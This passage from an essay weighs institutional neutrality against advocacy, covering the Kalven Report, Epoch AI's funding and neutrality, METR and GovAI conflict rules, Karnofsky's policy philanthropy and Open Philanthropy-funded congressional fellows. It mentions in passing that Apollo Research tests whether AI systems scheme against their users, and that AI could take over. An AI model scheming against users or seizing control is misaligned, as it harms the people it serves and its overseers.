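If alarmed staff follow his advice, though, those who remain will be less alarmed on average. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 60 of them alarmed, and half of the alarmed ones leave. The alarmed share falls from 60% to 43% (30 of the remaining 70). The arithmetic is the same as for silence, but here the company's staff really is calmer. Soares argued in 2025 that politicians would be much more likely to realise that something was wrong if all alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, resigned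 together. The DeepMind researcher doubted this, because a company could point to the many employees who train models to follow instructions and call that alignment research.

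## Research organisations that take no position

An organisation that takes a position speaks for all its staff, including those who disagree, whereas a researcher who resigns in protest or signs a statement speaks for one person. American universities have argued for decades about whether to take positions, and the text they cite most often is two pages long.

### The Kalven Report

In February 1967, during the Vietnam War, the president of the University of Chicago asked seven professors, led by the legal scholar Harry Kalven Jr., what part the university should play in politics. They answered in the *Kalven Report* (1967) that the university should almost never take a collective position on the issues of the day, but that its professors and students should be free to take any position.

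The committee's main reason was that a university needs people who disagree. If 60% of the professors voted to condemn a war, the other 40% would work for an institution that had officially rejected their view, and the younger ones might decide it was safer to keep quiet. The committee thought no procedure could avoid this, so it wanted the university to be "the home and sponsor of critics" without becoming a critic itself. It also feared that a university that went into politics would become only a "second-rate political force".

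The committee allowed two exceptions. A university should fight back when somebody threatens free inquiry, as Chicago had done when legislators investigated it in the 1940s and 1950s. It also has to act as a body when it owns property, accepts money or awards honours. Chicago, for example, had to decide whether to give draft officials its male students' class ranks, and either choice would have affected who went to Vietnam. The committee said such acts might, in exceptional cases, conflict so badly with "paramount social values" that the university should weigh the consequences carefully.

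One member, the economist George Stigler, rejected this second exception. He wanted the university to manage its property honourably but never to use it to promote moral or political values. Four decades later, because of the genocide in Darfur, some students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in Sudan. They went to see Kalven's son Jamie, who says both sides were still arguing within the framework of his father's report. The majority's wording allowed the students to argue that genocide was an exceptional case, which Stigler's would not have done.

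The main objection to institutional neutrality is that silence favours the status quo, since a government at war can ignore a university that says nothing about the war. In *Institutional Neutrality Is a Copout*, Jenkins (2025) wants colleges to speak with "their own true voices". Even Jamie Kalven thinks "neutrality" is the wrong word and has suggested "institutional silence", according to the Chicago Maroon's *Jamie Kalven Discusses the Kalven Report and Institutional Neutrality*.

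The objection is right about investments, because a university that keeps its shares has made a choice. It is less convincing about statements. Silence helps whichever side the institution would have opposed, and sometimes that side wants change. If most professors would have condemned a new law, their university's silence helps the law's supporters. This may be why *The politics of institutional neutrality* (2025) connects the rule with a long-standing agenda of American conservatives. Professors in the United States mostly lean left, so conservatives lose little when universities keep quiet.

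The committee's reasons also do not apply to every organisation. People who join a campaign against cages for hens have chosen its cause, so the campaign does not wrong them by taking a position. Free speech defenders such as FIRE argue for neutrality on the grounds that universities exist for honest debate. A research group can use the same argument if its staff really disagree and their disagreement improves the research.

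### What Epoch AI leaves out

Epoch AI says in *Making sense of AI* that its purpose is to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", and it promises to "study facts without an agenda". It began in 2021, when volunteers started collecting data on AI models. It now tracks models, chips and data centres, tests what AI systems can do, and forecasts their economic effects.

Epoch AI states in *Funders* that it does not lobby or advocate for specific policies. It will still point out what a policy would do. For example, some proposed laws would apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers such a law would cover, and add that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold. That advice is conditional on wanting to cover few developers, and a legislator who wants to cover more can use the same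 estimate.

Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, because its staff are split. It takes on projects that may speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is to improve public understanding. This rule involves a value judgement, since it puts understanding ahead of any harm or good from faster progress. Sevilla has said that Epoch accepts this trade-off, and that some of its work, including a mathematics test called FrontierMath, plausibly speeds up AI development.

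Epoch is also quiet about the dangers of AI. A critic asked how its podcast could discuss AI replacing human workers within five to ten years without hinting at any risk. Sevilla, speaking for himself, replied that management had chosen not to discuss risk publicly or work on measuring it. He said that people at Epoch disagreed about the risk, which made it hard to find a consensus to communicate, that talking about it would alienate sceptical stakeholders, and that the evidence was weaker than Epoch was comfortable writing about.

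The disagreement among staff is a good reason, and much the same as the Kalven committee's. The fear of losing sceptics is different, since an organisation that drops a subject to keep one audience isn't being neutral between audiences. Dropping the subject may still be sensible, because somebody who is already alarmed will probably use Epoch's data anyway, whereas a sceptic who takes Epoch for a campaign group may stop reading.

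Whether the evidence is too thin depends on how much is enough, which Rudner thought was always partly a question of values. Nobody had conclusive evidence about when AI would replace workers either, but Epoch's staff were willing to discuss that. Sevilla answered that they prefer to use abstractions they have studied. His example was the podcast's discussion of how biological humans might own a shrinking share of the economy, which he noted could happen through an AI takeover or a peaceful transition. This fairly describes what Epoch had studied, but most listeners would want to know which of the two to expect.

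Some stakeholders told Sevilla they hoped Epoch would gain influence first and speak publicly about risk later. He was not comfortable with this, and told people to expect Epoch to discuss risk about as much as before, even as its influence grew, unless it found more evidence or better tools for discussing it. He seems right to refuse, because readers who knew that a neutral organisation planned to use their trust for a later campaign would have reason to doubt its data now. If readers didn't know about the plan, it would be a slow form of stealth advocacy.

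### When the director has opinions

Epoch encourages its staff to give their personal opinions, as the Kalven committee would have wanted. But readers find it hard to separate an organisation from the person who runs it.

In 2025 Sevilla summarised his own views on AI in posts on X. He put the chance that AI turns out to be bad for humans overall at 15%, worried more about concentrated power than about a violent takeover, and on balance favoured faster development. He said he "selfishly" wanted his friends and family to benefit, and he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum took these posts as a description of Epoch's company culture, and Sevilla explained that his views differed from those of his employees.

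Another member compared Sevilla to a politician, who should not give their mother's interests more weight than other constituents'. The comparison doesn't quite work, because nobody can speed up AI for Sevilla's parents alone. In practice he was favouring people who are alive now over people who will live later, as many effective altruists do. Epoch's rule requires only that his opinions stay out of its publications, and they did, but readers could still attribute them to Epoch.

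### The staff who left to automate work

Former Epoch staff have acted on very different beliefs. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, started Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against the people who use them. Another, Tamay Besiroglu, left in 2025 with three other employees to start the company Mechanize.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. They expected fully automating labour to produce "vast abundance" and wanted to bring it about "as soon as possible". The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that the company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, starting with software development.

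Many effective altruists were angry that the founders, after years of support from funders worried about AI risk, would now use the skills and reputations they had built to speed up AI. One campaigner called Matthew Barnett a traitor. Barnett replied that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down, that Mechanize had entirely separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of data or tools from his earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that employees should owe permanent loyalty to the views of their employer's donors.

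Someone pointed out that a temporary duty would support the critics' case as well as a permanent one. A lawyer who changed sides halfway through a lawsuit couldn't excuse it by saying that loyalty can't last forever. But a lawyer has agreed to represent a client. Barnett had been arguing publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so any funder who wanted to know his opinion could have looked it up.

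The best defence of the grants is that the funders wanted information and got it. Sevilla said that two senior people at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress because it fed directly into their models. *AI 2027*, whose perspective Sevilla disagrees with, also relied heavily on Epoch's work. Coefficient Giving evidently still thinks the information is worth paying for. In October 2026, a year and a half after Mechanize launched, it gave Epoch $22.7 million, nearly half of its total grants to the organisation to date.

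One person asked whether an organisation whose views have changed should return its unspent donations. A progressive campaign group that moved to the centre shouldn't use progressives' donations to promote its new position. But Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts, which it kept producing. An organisation that never promised to promote a position has less reason to return donations when its director's opinions change.

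A better version of the complaint is that funders who want forecasters with a variety of opinions have to accept that some will leave and act on those opinions, and each time this happens the next such grant becomes harder to justify. This version doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a promise. To use invented numbers, suppose a grant buys information worth 10 units and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a harmful company. If the company would do 30 units of harm, the grant is still worth 7. If it would do 150, the grant is worth −5. The value of the grant therefore depends heavily on how much difference one start-up can make. Many other companies are trying to automate work, and most start-ups fail, which suggests the smaller figure. People who think every month of delay is very valuable will prefer the larger one.

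### Whether stricter rules would have helped

Some critics concluded that organisations like Epoch should hire people who share their funders' aims. This would strengthen the self-selection that already makes people who forecast AI risk more worried about it than people who never took up the subject. If Epoch hired only people who thought AI dangerous, readers would learn very little from a finding that AI was dangerous.

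The damage might be smaller than that suggests, because people can share a concern and still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Some expect it to arrive late but still don't want anyone to hurry it. Others think a catastrophe is unlikely but too terrible to risk. So hiring for shared concern would distort estimates of risk more than estimates of when AI will be able to do a particular job, and Epoch mostly publishes the second kind. Even so, the sceptics Sevilla wants to keep as readers would soon notice who worked there.

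Another proposal was to hire people regardless of their forecasts but have them agree not to do certain things afterward, such as founding a company that accelerates AI. Its supporters compared this to journalism, where people with different politics all agree not to take bribes from the subjects they cover.

The flaw in the proposal is that it burdens people unequally, whereas a rule against bribes burdens journalists of every party about the same. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless gives up nothing by promising not to start one, but someone who thinks they will make the world rich could give up a fortune. The second person won't sign, and Epoch will lose the forecasts it was hoping to get by hiring widely. Social pressure has the same drawback if it is strong enough to work. Many courts also refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from taking other jobs.

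Restrictions are safer when they burden both sides about equally. Epoch could forbid former staff to use its confidential data for any purpose. It could also ask them to wait six months before joining any organisation with a stake in AI policy, which would have delayed Apollo as well as Mechanize. That would still deter some applicants, but they might not all have the same opinion about AI. Epoch's actual practice is milder, in that it may negotiate a fair price with staff who want to make money from work they did there.

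### Who pays Epoch

A report can be free of value judgements and still come from an organisation with a lot of money at stake. Epoch names every donor who has given $70,000 or more. The gifts with a published amount total about $50 million, and Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of that. Sevilla says Epoch has had complete editorial control and has turned down topics that the funder's staff suggested. The size of the latest grant is some evidence for this, since Epoch's director had publicly favoured faster AI development. But an organisation that gets nearly all its donations from one funder will find it hard to publish something that would seriously upset that funder.

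Epoch also sells its services, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, government bodies and investment firms as clients, though it doesn't give the prices. The worst trouble so far came from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch revealed OpenAI's role only to contributors who explicitly asked, which Sevilla has called a mistake. Mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark may not have wanted to help an AI company, and neutral wording in the test would not have made up for that. Epoch now plans to tell all contributors who is paying, name the funders when it releases a benchmark, and keep ownership of future benchmarks.

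Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It explains that any gains will give it more money in the scenarios "when our work matters most". This makes sense as a hedge, because an AI boom would raise the salaries Epoch has to pay. By contrast, *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, bars staff from owning shares in the companies they write about or funds related to AI. Although that rule covers employees' own savings and Epoch's statement covers the organisation's, a reader could reasonably worry about either kind of investment.

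All of Epoch's sources of income are likely to grow if AI is advancing quickly. If its researchers found that progress was about to stall, the funder worried about AI would have less reason to pay for forecasts, the AI companies would have less money for contracts, and the shares Epoch holds would fall. So the bias to look for in Epoch's work is a tendency to make AI seem more important than it is. The funder's and the companies' influences may cancel out on policy, but both encourage this bias, and adding donors who are relaxed about the risk wouldn't remove it. Publishing the data helps, because outsiders can check it. Epoch could also sell the shares, which would be much easier than replacing its main funder.

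### Rules at other organisations

Other research groups separate research from advocacy differently. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that began at Yale in 2016. It aims to help decision-makers in government and industry. Much of its work compares the effects of different policies, but its researchers also make recommendations. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a study of British policy that proposed a new regulator for advanced AI.

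METR, which evaluates AI systems, is open about its view of the danger. It says humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that its evidence is meant to help the world avoid "catastrophic mistakes". It also sent the White House science office a list of suggested priorities in March 2025.

| Organisation | Policy recommendations | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
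| Epoch AI | None as an organisation | Paid contracts |
| GovAI | Some, in its researchers' reports | No donations from for-profit organisations, under an older rule |
| METR | Some | None, but it accepts free use of their models |
| Apollo Research | Proposals based on its findings | Fees for evaluating their models |

GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* told staff with a strong conflict to stay out of the decision and offer no opinion on it. GovAI needed this rule because the chair of its advisory board worked at DeepMind. Apollo Research charges the companies it tests, but its later *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any payment that depends on the result.

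METR has become stricter about which donations it accepts. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and METR got less than half its funding that way. It now refuses all such donations. METR tells readers what it fears and Epoch doesn't, so a sceptic about AI risk might trust Epoch more. But Epoch sells services to the companies METR assesses, while METR takes no money from them, so a critic of the industry might trust METR more.

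METR also restricts what its staff can say. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lets them comment on AI developers using only public information. They may say that a particular company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to having some ability. METR also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets when they might have inside knowledge.

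These limits on METR exist to protect companies' secrets, but they can keep the public as uninformed as a policy of neutrality would. An evaluator who sees something alarming in an unreleased model can't hint at it in an interview. Barnes has named confidentiality agreements as one of the main things that discourage criticism of AI companies, along with the companies' informal power over people who want to work with them and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than advocates. In 2025, Epoch was considering whether to test models before release and worried that it would have to keep the results to itself.

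METR has declared its concern about AI, but it also publishes results that seem to weaken the case for that concern. In a 2025 experiment, it found that experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use the AI tools of the time. Many METR researchers thought AI was advancing quickly, and they feared that readers would conclude AI was useless. METR (2025) describes how the researchers chose a title for the main chart. "Developers Overestimate Speedup" had stronger statistical support and fitted their view of the lesson. Using the paper's bland title would have avoided the problem, but they expected people to share the chart without the paper and invent a message for it.

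The researchers put the slowdown in the chart's title because it was a real result and in some tension with METR's earlier findings. They also added as much context as would fit, including the developers' experience and the size of their projects. They reasoned that if their own picture of AI was wrong, a title that played down the slowdown would pass their mistake on to everyone who saw the chart.

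## Philanthropists who pay for policy change

Philanthropists can change policy without writing about it themselves, by paying people who do. In October and November 2013, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published several blog posts about how this works. The project he was running later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main donor.

Karnofsky's *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* begins with how much governments spend. By one estimate, which leaves out two funds that governments largely pay for, the US government alone spent more on global health aid than foundations and charities combined. If a government spends $10 billion a year on aid, a $5 million campaign that makes 1% of that money twice as useful does as much good in a year as a $100 million donation. For some problems, such as legal limits on migration, changing the law is the only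 clear way to help.

### What the money buys

*The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics* (Karnofsky, 2013) lists the most common ways to turn money into influence. The table applies them to the invented bill to ban cages for laying hens.

| Route | What a supporter of the ban might pay for |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | An expert who shows a friendly legislator a loophole in the bill's definition of "cage" |
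| Think tanks and academic research | A phase-in plan that farmers could accept |
| Grassroots organising | Staff who help worried residents write to their legislators |
| Litigation | A lawsuit arguing that cages break an existing cruelty law |
| Media | A group that presses newspapers to cover egg farms |
| Long-term networks | Training for young lawyers who care about animals |
| Elections | Advertisements for Rivera |

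Karnofsky found it more helpful to think of lobbying as a "legislative subsidy" than as the trade of campaign donations for votes that many people imagine. In this view, lobbyists mostly work with lawmakers who already share their values and give them expertise and arguments. Money can also help a small group of passionate constituents to organise, and such a group may influence a politician more than a larger one whose members care only slightly. Karnofsky thought the link between money and policy was perhaps strongest when it was slow and indirect.

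The think tank's phase-in plan could be entirely value-neutral even though the donor paid for it because it helps the ban. Readers couldn't tell the donor's motive from the text.

Karnofsky had long been wary of gifts that turn other people into adversaries. Projects with intelligent opponents are harder to predict, and a donor blinded by ideology may back the wrong side, in which case even a success does harm. Both risks are lower for a charity that hands out bed nets, because nobody campaigns against preventing malaria.

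He became more positive about politics when he saw how unequal the sides can be, for reasons unrelated to who is right. A farm subsidy might cost each of 300 million people $10 a year and pay 30,000 farms $100,000 each. Hardly anyone will write to a legislator about $10, but the farm owners will write to protect their $100,000. Many of the people who would gain most from looser immigration rules are foreigners who can't vote. Existing policies are also hard to change, which protects bad laws along with good ones.

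This reasoning leads donors into some of the fights that Hanson advises them to avoid by pulling sideways. It is a good argument that extra money will go far, but it doesn't show which side deserves the money, since a group may also be small because its idea is bad. Karnofsky had in mind the side that "a consensus of informed humanitarians" would favour. People with very different values can agree that a farm subsidy is wasteful, but a voter who puts compatriots first has no reason to defer to humanitarians on immigration.

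### Preparing for a moment nobody can predict

Karnofsky took much of his thinking about strategy from Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official. Their 2011 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform had worked for decades, spent hundreds of millions of dollars and brought small businesses into the discussion early, and Congress passed their law in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions had the backing of large companies and of a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

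Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, a funder can't learn much by copying the winner. Opponents also adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it.

They advise funders to make many different bets, judge them together over the longest feasible period, and assess organisations rather than individual campaigns. A good organisation can respond to unforeseen opportunities. To recognise a good organisation, a funder needs staff who know the field well and can weigh biased sources, much as an intelligence analyst does.

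Patience matters because even an excellent strategy can produce no victories. Suppose a foundation makes 20 grants of $1 million, each with an independent 5% chance of a victory worth $40 million. Each grant has an expected value of $2 million, twice its cost, but the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they do, the foundation's record will look the same as that of a foundation with a terrible strategy.

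*Assessing Advocacy*, a response also published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers funders more structure. It lists nine conditions to check, including effective champions and favourable timing, and is meant to assist expert judgement. But both approaches measure influence, so an organisation that is very good at getting harmful laws passed would do well on either, and Karnofsky's worry about being on the wrong side remains.

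In *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (2013), Karnofsky saw much merit in building organisations for the long term, but said he had not checked the case studies behind the idea. He also worried that groups he strengthened might agree with him at the time of the grant but disagree by the time they had any effect. Epoch AI's funders experienced something like this when former staff founded a company to automate work.

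Suppose an organisation that wins a policy change does good worth V if it still shares the donor's aims, and equal harm if it has come to oppose them. If it has a 3% chance of turning against those aims each year, and never turns back, the chance p that it still shares them is 74% after ten years and 54% after twenty. The expected value of a victory, (2p − 1)V, is then 0.47V after ten years and only 0.09V after twenty. Most groups that drift will probably end up doing something the donor finds useless rather than harmful, which makes long-term grants look better than this. Still, a funder who plans for decades should care a lot about who will choose the organisation's next director.

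Karnofsky mentions two alternatives. A donor could look for issues where the existing policy is already giving way, as marijuana laws were in 2013, and try to influence what replaces it. Or, like the Pew Charitable Trusts, a donor could choose issues where results seem likely within about five years, even if other issues are more important.

### Putting a price on a campaign

The charity Oxfam persuaded Ghana's government to spend some of its oil money on small farmers. Peter Singer compared the cost of the campaign with the increase in public spending on agriculture and estimated a one-year return of 580%. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, doubts that this is a good model for choosing campaigns.

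The figure means that each dollar of campaigning was followed by roughly six dollars of farm spending. To get from there to the good Oxfam did, you also need to know how much of the credit belongs to Oxfam, how many years the spending lasts, and how much more good the money does on farms than it would have done elsewhere in the budget. If Oxfam deserves half the credit, the policy lasts five years and the money does 20% more good on farms, each dollar achieves

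6 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.2 = 3 dollars' worth of good.

If the government reverses the policy after one year, that falls to 60 cents. It also falls to 60 cents if Oxfam deserves only a tenth of the credit, or if Singer's example is the one success among five equally expensive campaigns. (All the figures except the six dollars are invented.)

Lechterman points out costs and benefits that a one-year calculation leaves out. No single campaign's budget includes the decades Oxfam had spent building its reputation and local partnerships. But even a well-publicised defeat might have strengthened the international norm that a country's people should share in its oil wealth.

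Health charities set a demanding standard for policy campaigns. *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (Freiman 2025, Social Philosophy and Policy) cites GiveWell's figure of more than 200,000 lives saved for $2 billion, or about $10,000 a life. To match that, a $10 million campaign has to save 1,000 lives in expectation. If the reform would save 100,000 lives, the campaign must raise the reform's chance of passing by one percentage point. If it raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, spending the money on bed nets would have saved ten times as many people in expectation. I doubt that anyone can reliably tell in advance which of those two effects a campaign will have.

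Lechterman concludes more broadly from problems like this that the movement's methods don't carry over to politics. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not others, but they can't randomly assign countries to different trade rules. Donors who insist on the best evidence will therefore neglect reforms that might do far more good. Lechterman's example is China's agricultural reforms, which economists credit with lifting 800 million people out of poverty. Even when such donors turn to politics, he expects them to prefer single victories with a measurable return to the slow work of building a movement.

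This criticism of the 580% figure is fair, but it is less fair to Karnofsky, who had written in 2013 that GiveWell's usual criteria probably wouldn't work for policy and that he didn't expect to find "proven, repeatable interventions" there. Lechterman grants that the movement's official commitments don't stop it from adapting its methods.

### The loudest voice in the room

Lechterman's other objection applies even to campaigns that work. He thinks rich donors who outspend their opponents are doing something similar to shouting everyone else down at a town meeting. It would be wrong to win an argument that way, because a loud voice doesn't make anyone's opinion more credible.

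His example is American schools. From the late 1990s, a few large foundations, including the Gates and Walton foundations, promoted more choice and competition in public education. They created advocacy groups, helped elect sympathetic officials and gave poor schools grants with conditions attached. Surveys found that ordinary people were much less likely than the wealthy to support these reforms, but opponents had far less money. Campaigns abroad trouble him more, because a foreign donor who changes Ghana's budget won't have to live with the result.

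Tax subsidies add to the complaint. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that American taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-wealthy donor gives to charity. An egg farmer may therefore be helping to pay for a think tank that wants to ban cages. The report's publisher, the Institute for Policy Studies, discloses that it receives grants from a foundation itself, though this doesn't weaken the report's case.

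Lechterman argues that the objection also applies to direct aid, such as bed nets, because such aid gives outsiders the power to decide which villages get help and to withdraw it. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Brian Berkey, who also write on the ethics of giving, asked him whether poor people are already under other people's power, in which case aid might reduce that power. He accepts that aid can be justified this way, but would be surprised if nets and deworming pills were the best way to give poor people more power.

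Lechterman offers three partial solutions. The first comes from the political theorist Rob Reich, who holds that foundations are legitimate when they try out social programmes that then have to win public approval. A donor could pay some farms to convert from cages to barns, publish the results and let the legislature decide. This approach suits hen welfare better than existential risk, because a treaty on superintelligence can't be tested on a small scale first.

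Donors could also pay for the people affected to organise and speak for themselves, although outside money can make a local movement look foreign. This wouldn't work for hens or future generations, who can't organise. Donors could instead limit themselves to offsetting the influence of other powerful groups, such as tobacco companies that advertise in poor countries.

That last option is close to Karnofsky's argument about farm subsidies, and I think it is the best defence of political philanthropy, partly because it also gives donors a point at which to stop. If the egg industry spends $5 million against the cage ban and the ban's supporters have $1 million, a gift of $4 million makes the two sides equal. A gift of $20 million would make the donor the biggest spender in the dispute. This limit is hard to apply because both sides of most disputes sincerely believe they are the weaker one.

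Lechterman's two objections are also in tension. A donor who builds a movement that shapes public opinion for thirty years has adapted well to politics, but has also gained much more unequal influence than one who pays for a single budget campaign.

### Building fences

Freiman's article answers critics who want effective altruists to do more politics and less charity. In his main example, hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the townspeople are organising to build a fence that would stop others from falling in. Your help would make no difference to whether the fence gets built, but you would save several children if you volunteered as a lifeguard. Freiman thinks you should obviously be a lifeguard, and that giving to a malaria charity instead of joining a large political cause is the same choice.

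The example assumes that your help with the fence is useless, but a donor to a real campaign usually can't be sure that their gift will be. Suppose a reform would save 10,000 lives and will pass once its supporters have spent enough, but nobody knows how much that is, and every amount up to $100 million is equally likely. A $10,000 gift then has a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive, so it saves one life in expectation, the same as a $10,000 gift to GiveWell's charities. If the reform would save 40,000 lives, the gift to the campaign is four times better. A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars can sometimes fund the whole campaign.

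Freiman does allow that many small donors could sometimes succeed together. An organiser could promise to spend their pledges only if the total reaches $10 million, and otherwise to return each $5,000 pledge with a $200 bonus. Donors would then lose nothing by pledging first. The organiser would take the risk instead, and would owe nearly $400,000 in bonuses if the appeal fell one donor short. Somebody would also have to know that $10 million is enough to pass the reform, and Teles and Schmitt would say nobody can know that.

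He recommends that effective altruists back reforms that are important, neglected and achievable, such as more public money for preventing pandemics. He cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion. He expects little popular opposition to this, because voters notice when their prescriptions cost more but not when the government moves a little of its annual budget of over $6 trillion to pandemic prevention.

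Freiman doesn't address the objection about unequal influence, and this last point strengthens it. A democratic critic will be uneasy about rich donors who look for decisions that voters aren't watching. The example itself seems harmless, because most voters would probably be glad of better protection against pandemics if they heard about it. But a donor who would be embarrassed if voters heard about a campaign has a good reason to drop it.

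In *Shifting Out of Neutral*, Buchanan (2026) calls institutional neutrality a fallacy. Buchanan heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations. He was bothered that several providers of donor-advised funds, accounts through which people give to charities of their choice, stopped passing on gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center. They did so after the Justice Department indicted the civil rights group. One provider, Fidelity Charitable, cited a policy on organisations under investigation, but had not applied it to Harvard.

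Buchanan is right that a rule applied to one organisation and not another isn't neutral. He also objects to the rule itself because it lets a politicised prosecutor decide who receives donations. He says he would object equally if a future administration indicted the conservative Federalist Society. But he doesn't think funders should comment on everything.

### Fellows in Congress

Some of the most disputed funding in this field pays for staff who don't present themselves as advocates. The October 2023 Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technical experts for policy work. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to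 pay such salaries. Horizon fellows worked for three senators leading the work on AI legislation and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before building advanced AI.

Critics told Politico that the network would shift attention from present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, to the risk of human extinction. They also feared that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those leading companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

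Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Its spokesperson denied that anyone involved wanted to make money, and argued that the proposed rules would cost the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. The Senate offices that replied said either that senators made their own decisions or that the fellow had little to do with AI policy.

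These answers deal fairly well with the suspicion that somebody was giving the fellows orders, but they don't fully answer the complaint about attention. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it likely, but probably few who consider it science fiction apply.

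Even a perfectly impartial fellow changes what an office works on. A senator who has an expert on engineered pandemics but none on housing will ask better questions about pandemics, and probably more of them. The programme also resembles two routes on Karnofsky's list, supplying expertise to lawmakers and building a long-term network. It differs from lobbying mainly because the fellow works for the senator.

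Later evidence is mixed. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. That would be unusual for a disciplined lobby. But one fellow's profile described work "supporting export controls" on a House committee, and many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. The influence can also outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, reports that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service.

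### What disclosure repairs

David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure" of where the fellows came from. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story in Fortune, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" seems too strong, because Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website. But a lobbyist or constituent who met a fellow in a senator's office might not have thought to look there. Stating where fellows came from on their business cards would do more good than listing grants on a web page.

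Disclosure lets readers take a writer's motives into account, and sometimes it makes the writer more believable. Buchanan mentions that his organisation receives money from Fidelity Charitable, whose decision he criticises. This gives readers more reason to take his criticism seriously, since his organisation could lose a grant because of it.

Naming the immediate donor doesn't always reveal whose money it is. The Washington Examiner reports that Horizon has received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for many rich people in the technology industry. Policy documents can also stay private even when the funding is public. A researcher at the think tank RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, said he had shown an AI licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients of a later email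 to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final and said that funders can't influence its analysis.

Disclosure does nothing about unequal influence. Even if the public knows who paid for 15 fellows, groups that worry about privacy or housing still can't afford any. Disclosure can also lead people to dismiss sound work because of who paid for it. In September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. This backing is a good reason to check the warnings, but it can't show that they are false.

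Honesty about funding has also become riskier. Nolan and Forlini quote the Pentagon's research chief calling effective altruism's ideology "dangerous". A Republican office might now refuse a fellow whose salary comes from the movement's donors, however impartial the fellow is, so everyone involved has a reason to say less about the funding.

Stretton would go further than disclosure and bar congressional fellows from issues on which their funder has a policy interest. Senators would then have fellows who are experts in AI but are not allowed to work on it. A narrower rule could stop fellows from drafting a law that their funder is campaigning for, while letting them answer factual questions about it. Zwetsloot has suggested a better solution, in which Congress would employ enough experts of its own, on public salaries rather than donor money, to make programmes like his unnecessary.

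The programme continues until then. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised 2027 placements of up to two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

### Coefficient Giving now

Coefficient Giving still publishes the 2013 posts by Karnofsky, who left in 2024, with a note that some of the content may be outdated. By 2025 the organisation had programmes called Global Aid Policy and Global Public Health Policy, so it had settled his question about whether to fund policy work. Its spokesperson told Politico in 2023 that its grantees in AI policy included many who didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, on the ground that "the world is not ready for transformative AI" and that nobody has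 taken responsibility for some of the critical problems. Karnofsky made a similar argument from neglect about farm subsidies.

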